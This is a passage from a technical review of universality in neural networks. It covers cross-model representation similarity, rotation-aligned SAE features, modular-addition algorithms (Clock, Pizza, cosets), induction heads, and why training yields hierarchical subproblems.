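so it is 0 for anything that chance could easily produce and stays at 1 for a perfect match. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near which, without converging on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

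In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the inputs into one tree with the smallest possible total length and counts the links that two networks share. After the same correction, tree overlap also rose with capability. But the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be why the new measure had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap, and it makes the result weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems.

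In the more convincing half of their experiment, You and colleagues gave shared neighbours less weight when their distances differed between the two networks. When a 10% difference cut the weight to a little over a third, the local score fell to 39% of its original value. When they made the requirement ten times stricter, the score fell to 6%, and its increase with model capability also weakened. Vision and language models match much more closely in which items are neighbours than in how far apart those neighbours are.

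Even networks that agree about neighbours may agree only coarsely. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only ten vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections, where a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but pairs of models that process the same kind of input kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

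Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Within one category of pictures, different language models produced closely matching similarity rankings from the captions, and different vision models did the same from the pictures, but the two kinds of model ranked the pictures differently. Koepke and colleagues therefore accept that vision and language models share broad categories but reject the claim that they share a representation. They also found that, among recent language models, better performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with closer agreement with vision models, as it had in the original trend.

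That last finding depends on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models, including recent ones, on several collections. The correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with careful captions written by people and 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the careful captions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the reason for the difference. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning showed no significant relation to agreement with the vision model. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, also from November 2026, likewise found that correcting for noise in captions changes which models appear most aligned.

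Herbst and colleagues found that their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, higher than CLIP, whose training explicitly matches images to text. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. The researchers used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results restore the trend at the coarse level but do not answer the objection about fine detail.

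*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even closer agreement in internal structure would not be enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. Suppose two networks respond alike to horses and to cows seen in poor light. Both may represent horses and sometimes mistake a cow for one, or both may represent a category that includes some cows. Their similarity scores would be the same either way. Telling these possibilities apart would require looking at how each network uses the representation in a task.

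### Features that recur up to a rotation

If neurons are the wrong unit, features might match better across networks. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on different language models, paired their features by how strongly the activations correlated, and found significant similarity between the paired sets. Other researchers train one dictionary on several models at once. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, give each feature a separate direction in each model, and universal SAEs do much the same for vision models. This makes it easy to see which features two models share and which only one has. But the training rewards features that serve both models, so the shared ones are partly a product of the method. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features, which makes a mismatch between models hard to interpret.

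McCann (2026, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*) avoided the second difficulty by moving a single SAE from one network to another. An SAE's encoder identifies which features are present in the activations, and its decoder adds up those features' directions to rebuild the activations. McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one Pythia-70m, a small open language model with about 70 million weights, and applied it to copies trained from eight other seeds. In most layers, the SAE rebuilt their activations worse than a constant guess would have.

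McCann then computed the single rotation that brought the second network's activations closest to the first's on the same text. After this rotation, the same SAE accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were very large and, in McCann's tests, looked like random draws from all possible rotations. This suggests that separately trained transformers learn the same features but represent them in randomly rotated directions. That is plausible for the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so there is little to favor one set of axes over another. An MLP block does have such a function, which may be why some of its neurons recur across networks without any rotation.

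The evidence that the features match is weaker. In a smaller network that McCann also studied, the SAE reconstructed the rotated activations only slightly better than random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the two networks' activations have a similar overall shape. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. McCann accepts that the networks differ by more than a rotation.

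One of McCann's measurements is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed, the decoders' directions matched with an average cosine of more than 0.9, without any rotation. (A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical.) If the networks differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 features should typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann takes the high average as proof that comparing decoders is misleading but does not explain why it is so high. The SAEs may have started training from the same random directions and moved little, in which case the cosine would not be evidence about the networks. Nobody has tested the proposal on models with more than ten billion weights.

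McCann needed both networks' activations on the same text to find the rotation. A harder test is to translate between two models without any matching examples. Jha and colleagues (2025) did this with text embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a whole text or picture. They learned to translate embeddings from one model to another by requiring that the translated embeddings statistically resemble the second model's own, and that translating them back returns the originals. This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have a similar and irregular shape. It would fail for the four coloured objects, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the shape alone would not identify which corner is the red ball.

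Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, can map the representations of one model onto those of another, separately trained model when both handle images and text. Results like this are among the best reasons to think that models agree on more than which inputs lie close together. Koepke and colleagues reply that such results come from restricted settings, including experiments that match images and words for only 100 categories, and do not extend to large, varied datasets.

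### Strong or weak universality?

These results on strong universality, the claim that the same representations recur, disagree largely because they set different standards for a match. Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that match across networks, which is the strictest standard, but most neurons don't meet it. The rotation proposal requires only that networks have the same features in different directions, and the evidence for that is promising but incomplete. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis holds up best in its loosest form, which is that capable vision and language models tend to represent the same broad kinds of things as similar. The representations of models that process the same kind of input match in much finer detail.

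None of the similarity scores tests weak universality, the claim that the same algorithm recurs, because different algorithms can produce matching representations, just as the two sorting methods produce the same list. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks were functionally compatible even though their representations were misaligned.

One of McCann's experiments comes closer to the weak claim. Tiny transformers learned to check nested brackets, and a rotation matched their activations almost perfectly. McCann aligned their weights as closely as possible and measured how much ablating each of ten components harmed the output. The effects in one network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, so networks that represented the task in nearly the same way still relied on corresponding components to different degrees.

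## Do separately trained networks compute in the same way?

Similarity scores cannot test weak universality, so researchers have to work out the algorithm in each network and compare the algorithms. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small networks can learn the task perfectly, and its mathematics is well understood.

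### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised these pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

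The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. Let $n$ be the modulus and $k$ a whole number called the frequency. Each increase of 1 moves a number $k/n$ of the way around the circle, an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/n$, so the number $a$ has the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The network first looks up the coordinates of both inputs, $a$ and $b$. Its attention heads and MLP block then multiply and combine them to get the coordinates of the sum. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, those coordinates are

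$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta.$$

For each possible answer $c$, the output weights multiply these two values by $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ and add the products, which gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The network does this for a few frequencies and adds the results:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right).$$

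A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Every term therefore peaks at the correct answer, $c = a+b$ modulo $n$. With a modulus of 7, the correct answer to 5 + 4 is 2, and the scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
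| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With $k=1$ alone, the correct answer leads by only about 0.38. With both frequencies, it leads by about 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Combining frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With a modulus of 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at a frequency of 14 but −0.990 at a frequency of 35. It scores so high at 14 because eight steps make almost one full turn.

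Nanda and colleagues found that their network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of them from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The explanation therefore matches the outputs and passes the intervention test.

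They then trained the same design from four other seeds. All four networks also used this algorithm, but with three or four frequencies each, and no frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. Weak universality, but not strong universality, predicts this pattern. The trigonometric method also appears in a very different design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a diffusion model that had learned to add numbers shown as images combines periodic features through the same identities.

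### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even the algorithm can vary. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. The Clock must multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. Attention makes this easy because a head multiplies its attention weights by the information it copies, and both depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention weights, which cannot multiply in this way. It still learned to add perfectly modulo 59 and still placed the numbers on circles, but it seemed to average the two inputs' points instead of adding their angles. They called this method the Pizza.

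A clock face shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, as does the midpoint between 2 and 6, though nearer the centre. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. All three pairs add up to 8 on a 12-hour clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line that the midpoint is on. To do this, the network needs absolute values, which an MLP block can compute easily, but it doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

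The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formulas for the scores at one frequency show the same weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

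The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite positions on the circle. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

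These formulas suggest a way to tell the algorithms apart, because the score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between the inputs in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (the score depends entirely on the difference) to 1 (not at all). The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

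Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the study of these networks' algorithms for later work.

### Combining rearrangements

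Modular addition is the simplest of a large family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a wheel. Adding modulo 113 is the same as combining rotations of a wheel with 113 positions. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on this group receives two rearrangements and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

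Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network stores a table of numbers, a matrix, for each operation, and the matrices are chosen so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix of the combined operation. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

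where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. It is largest when $c$ has exactly the same effect as the two inputs combined. For rotations, the formula reduces to twice the cosine in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, which play the part of the frequencies.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and reported finding this algorithm in all of them. The matrices a network used, and the number of sets of them, varied with the seed. In 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the most common sets were a set of single numbers, which shows whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a set of four-by-four matrices. They called the evidence for universality mixed because the algorithm recurred but they could not predict which version of it a given seed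 would produce.

A year later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment for five and six objects and cast doubt on even the recurring algorithm. In its account, each neuron helps to check a simple fact about the combined rearrangement, for example whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves that object to some middle place, and the second fills place 1 from some middle place. The object arrives in place 1 only if the two middle places are the same. With five objects, the neuron therefore assigns the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the middle places for one rearrangement, and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when the places match. The nonlinear function also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with reversed signs responds to those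 cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify the rearrangement completely. The method is named after cosets, which in this example are sets of rearrangements that all move a given object to the same place.

The two proposed algorithms rank the possible answers in the same order for every input. Suppose each answer gets one point for every object that it puts in the correct place. The correct answer gets five points and any other gets at most three. This count is always exactly one more than the trace for the standard four-by-four matrices, so ranking by either gives the same order. The network's outputs alone therefore cannot show which algorithm it uses. Stander and colleagues' best evidence comes from inside the network, where almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. They concluded that it is very hard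 to be confident about an interpretation, even for a problem as simple and well understood as this one.

### One algorithm behind the circuits?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one problem in modular arithmetic into several smaller ones. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets.

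This works exactly only if the modulus has suitable factors. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, each increase of 1 is a sixth of a turn, so a number's position on the circle depends only on its remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, no two numbers share a position, but some are close together. McCracken and colleagues call a group of these neighbours an approximate coset. In the example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the frequency $k=1$ gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, while $k=2$ gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza both carry out one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the network combines the results. Differences in frequency matter even less, because relabelling each number $a$ as $2a$ modulo 7 turns a wave of frequency 2 into one of frequency 1.

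The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus if the frequencies are picked at random. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads by more than 0.4. For a modulus ten thousand times larger, twelve are enough for a lead of more than 1.2. In trained networks, the number did grow roughly logarithmically. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of designs and training settings. One exception is MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn every possible frequency. Nobody knows why adding a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful.

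The abstract algorithm fits so many circuits partly because it leaves out most of their details. Any run of equally spaced numbers counts as an approximate coset, so a neuron that follows a sine wave will almost automatically be active on one. The informative findings are that the neurons follow sine waves and that a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that cosets, exact or approximate, explain what networks learn on every group. They cite Stander and colleagues' results on rearrangements but did not test the many groups in between.

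Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. They modelled the input to each first-layer neuron as a sum of two waves,

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi),$$

where the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ determine where each wave peaks. They then considered all the neurons with the same frequency together. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group's activations form a flat disc, which is the same shape as the Pizza's midpoints. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so both belong to one family. The Clock, in which every pair of inputs lands on the rim of a circle, cannot occur in such a layer.

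Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. In networks with either constant or ordinary attention, these inputs were usually pairs with $a$ close to $b$, as expected if the phases were equal. A network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock also contained the disc. Only networks that received the two inputs side by side, without adding or averaging them first, formed a torus. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

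This is good evidence that the two kinds of attention produce similar first layers, but the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores remains. For deeper layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared shapes by counting their holes, which does not distinguish a thin circle from a wide, uneven ring. Yet the width of the ring reflects how much the scores depend on the difference between the inputs, and that dependence distinguished the Pizza from the Clock.

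The right level of description depends on what we want to predict. We can predict from the abstract algorithm that a network will fail if we remove all its main frequencies, but we have to examine the particular network to learn which frequencies those are. To predict that a network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers, we need to know how it combines the two points. All of these are descriptions at Marr's algorithmic level, so saying that two networks use the same algorithm doesn't specify how much detail they share.

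Results from small networks may also not carry over to networks that learn many tasks at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It has no separate mechanisms for the cycles of months, weekdays and hours.

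### Induction heads

The best-known candidate for a universal circuit in language models uses induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again, a model with this circuit predicts "Sally". Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give this example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information from each token to the next. At "Sally", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Aunt", its query matches the key at "Sally", because that key contains the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". The head then copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. The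 circuit works equally well for an invented name, because it does not need to have encountered the name in training.

Induction heads appear abruptly during training, along with a sharp drop in the model's error. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported them in models of various sizes, usually at similar relative depths. Researchers still disagree about how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. Researchers identify induction heads by what they do, so finding them in many models shows that the function recurs. To show that the mechanism recurs too, they have to check in each model that the head depends on a previous-token head.

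### When are two circuits the same?

The location of a head cannot settle whether two circuits are the same, since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which circuits can correspond:

| Respect | Two circuits correspond if |
|---|---|
| Functional | they do the same job |
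| Developmental | they appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | they are in similar layers, counted from the start or as a fraction of the depth |
| Relational | they interact with other parts in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head |
| Configurational | their weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement |

Induction heads correspond at least approximately in the first four respects. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' discs are evidence of the fifth kind of correspondence. Trott thinks only functional correspondence is strictly necessary for two circuits to be the same, but that the other kinds make it more plausible that they are.

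Separately trained networks often seem to develop in similar ways. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott, the circuits developed on similar timelines across model sizes. Several studies have found that specialised circuits begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens of training text.

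Trott tested developmental and positional agreement on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The 36 models processed ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 points in their training. For every head $h$ and every sentence of $T$ tokens, Trott calculated the average share of attention that each token gave to the one before it:

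$$R_h = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A perfect previous-token head would score 1.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all models and training steps. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, previous-token attention emerged slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent than the timing. In the smallest models, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their position differed even more between models of different sizes.

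The correlations are less impressive than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated. All the models also came from one family and had the same training data, so the timing may reflect how they were trained. Trott measured only where the heads attended. Without ablating the heads, we cannot tell whether they affected the models' predictions in the same way.

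Trott chose this simple case, reasoning that if findings do not carry over between seeds of one design, they are unlikely to carry over between designs. Trott also argues that such comparisons will still be needed once automated tools can find the circuits in each new model, because researchers will then have descriptions of many models and need a way to say how those models are similar and different.

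## Why would a network break a problem into simpler subproblems?

Researchers who look for circuits assume that a network's computation has parts they can study separately. Training doesn't guarantee this, because gradient descent reduces the error whether or not the resulting weights form parts that a person could describe. We therefore need a reason to expect training to produce a hierarchy of subproblems.

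### Two watchmakers and a safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gave a general reason why complex systems so often consist of parts within parts. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the work on the current group.

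Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora finishes a group of ten without interruption about 90% of the time, because $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption about 0.004% of the time, because $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. Hora has to complete 111 groups for each watch, but this takes only about 1,170 steps on average, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. Herbert Simon's rough estimate of this ratio was 4,000. He concluded that hierarchies are common in nature because, among possible complex systems, they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

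Hierarchies are also easier to understand if their parts interact weakly. Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, but those of different rooms take days. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, only the average temperature of each room matters to the rest. Researchers hope neural networks are similar, so that they can describe what a circuit passes on without describing everything inside it. But very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, so we can't assume that neural networks are.

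The watchmakers are a poor model of gradient descent, which changes all the weights at once and doesn't lose its progress when someone pauses it. Another of Herbert Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can set the dials separately and will need only about 500.

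In training, a drop in the error corresponds to the click. If solving one subproblem reduces the error before the rest of the network works, gradient descent can find that solution first and build on it. If a solution helps only once all the others are in place, nothing guides training towards it.

### What a network gains from depth

The safe shows why subproblems can make a solution easier to find. They can also make it much smaller. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compared deep networks with shallow ones, which have a single hidden layer, on functions such as

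$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8) = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\;h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

This function is a binary tree of seven smaller functions with two inputs each. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $\varepsilon$ the largest error we allow, and $m$ the smoothness of the functions, meaning how many times we can differentiate them. The number of units a network needs is then of the order of

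$$N_{\text{shallow}} \sim \varepsilon^{-d/m}, \qquad N_{\text{deep}} \sim (d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}.$$

Ignoring the constants in both formulas, with $d=8$, $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a shallow network needs $10^8$ (100 million) units and a deep one needs $7 \times 10^2 = 700$. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs $10^{16}$ units and the deep one needs 1,500.

The difference comes from how quickly a grid grows with the number of inputs. Recording a function's value at every point of a grid with ten values for each input takes 100 million points for eight inputs but only 100 for two, and the tree needs only seven two-input grids. Errors in the early functions do little harm, because a small change in a smooth function's inputs changes its output only slightly. The network doesn't have to match the tree exactly, as long as its connections include the tree's.

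The figure for shallow networks covers all functions of a given smoothness, only some of which are tree-shaped. Poggio and colleagues reasoned that a shallow network's design can't take advantage of the tree, but this doesn't prove that every tree-shaped function needs 100 million units. Mathematicians have proved that shallow networks need vastly more units than deep ones for certain functions, but no such proof was available for others, including a polynomial that Poggio and colleagues used as an example.

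The result matters in practice only if real tasks have this shape. Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco (2015) argued in *I-theory on depth vs width* that object recognition does, because most images contain several overlapping objects, each made of parts. In the later work, Poggio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Networks whose units each received input from only a small patch of the layer below did much better than networks without this restriction, even when the weights differed from patch to patch. This suggests that the benefit came from solving small local problems.

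Like the universal approximation theorem, these formulas don't establish that gradient descent will find suitable weights.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial tasks, in which every subproblem is known in advance, to study what training finds. This family of tasks, called the Random Hierarchy Model, generates each example from the top down. A class has $m$ alternative spellings, each a group of $s$ high-level symbols. Each of those symbols has $m$ spellings as a group of lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. The researchers pick the rules at random for each task and then keep them fixed. No group can spell two different symbols. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and has to work out the class.

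Here is a small example with two levels, groups of two and two spellings each:

| Symbol | Spellings |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | ab or bc |
| Class 2 | ca or bb |
| a | xy or zx |
| b | yy or xz |
| c | zz or yx |

Class 1 might become ab, which then becomes zxyy when zx replaces a and yy replaces b. The pair xy can also replace a, so Cagnetta and colleagues call xy and zx synonyms. Swapping one for the other never changes the class. A network that has learned the synonyms can treat the four letters as two symbols, which leaves a much smaller problem.

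Two-layer networks learned a task only after training on a sizeable share of all its possible examples. Networks deeper than the hierarchy needed far fewer. With $n_c$ classes, the number was about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L.$$

For ten classes, ten spellings, groups of two and three levels, this gives 10,000 training examples, while there are 100 million possible ones.

A network can discover synonyms from how often they occur with each class. In the table above, strings that start with xy or zx always belong to class 1, while strings that start with yy or xz belong to each class half the time. Groups with the same frequencies are probably synonyms, so the labels carry information about the hidden symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a simplified network can use this information after a single step of gradient descent.

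The trace is faint when there are many levels. Let $v$ be the number of different symbols at each level. A class can lead to a given position through $m^L$ sequences of choices, which spread over $mv$ possible groups. Each group therefore gets about $m^{L-1}/v$ of the sequences. By the same averaging as in the central limit theorem, the differences between groups shrink as this number grows. In a training set of $P$ examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ combine a given group with a given class, and this number determines the random error in the counts. Relative to the average count,

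$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^{L-1}}{v}\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which is the number of examples that the deep networks needed.

The model also predicts that if a network solves the subproblems in order, its hidden layers should stop distinguishing synonyms, starting with those at the lowest level. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to how much they differed between two unrelated inputs. In trained networks, swapping the lowest-level synonyms made almost no difference from the second layer onwards, swapping those at the next level made almost none from the third layer onwards, and so on. The networks needed about as many training examples to become insensitive to synonyms as they did to learn the task.

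Cagnetta and colleagues then chose the rules so that every group was equally common in every class. The tasks still had a hierarchy of subproblems, but the lowest-level groups no longer gave any hint of the class. Deep networks now did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible examples. They also lost their advantage when trained in a "lazy" regime, in which the internal features hardly change. A deep network can therefore fail to learn a task's hierarchy even if it could represent it.

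It's less clear how well the model describes real data. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that a network would need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they had to guess the number of levels and synonyms, so this is a weak check. Real sentences also differ from the model, in which every symbol has a fixed place and all spellings are equally common.

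### Looking for subproblems in trained networks

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks that had learned tasks with two known parts solved those parts separately. In one task, a network saw four images and had to find the odd one out. In three, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke one of these two rules. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by comparing each image with a template that combined both.

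To tell these apart, Lepori and colleagues froze the trained weights, searched for a small subset that could check "inside" but not "touching", and removed that subset from the full network. If the network handles the two checks separately, removing the subset should impair the "inside" check but leave the "touching" check mostly intact. They repeated the test on other pairs of visual rules and on grammatical agreement in sentences.

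Most results showed the expected pattern, but to varying degrees. In a task that combined "touching" with the number of shapes, the image network had a small, separate subnetwork for "touching" but not for number. The search can create a subnetwork, since choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three of their results, including the one for number, were not significantly different from those of the random networks. The rest are good evidence that networks can learn to separate subproblems without being designed to. Language models already trained on general text separated them more reliably.

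A network with separate parts doesn't necessarily reuse them. Lepori and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Róbert Csordás and others in which a network used different subnetworks for addition and multiplication. But in datasets of combined instructions, subnetworks that solved one portion of the data often failed on another. The 2021 study didn't look for the individual operations within those instructions, so it doesn't show whether the network had learned any of them as reusable parts.

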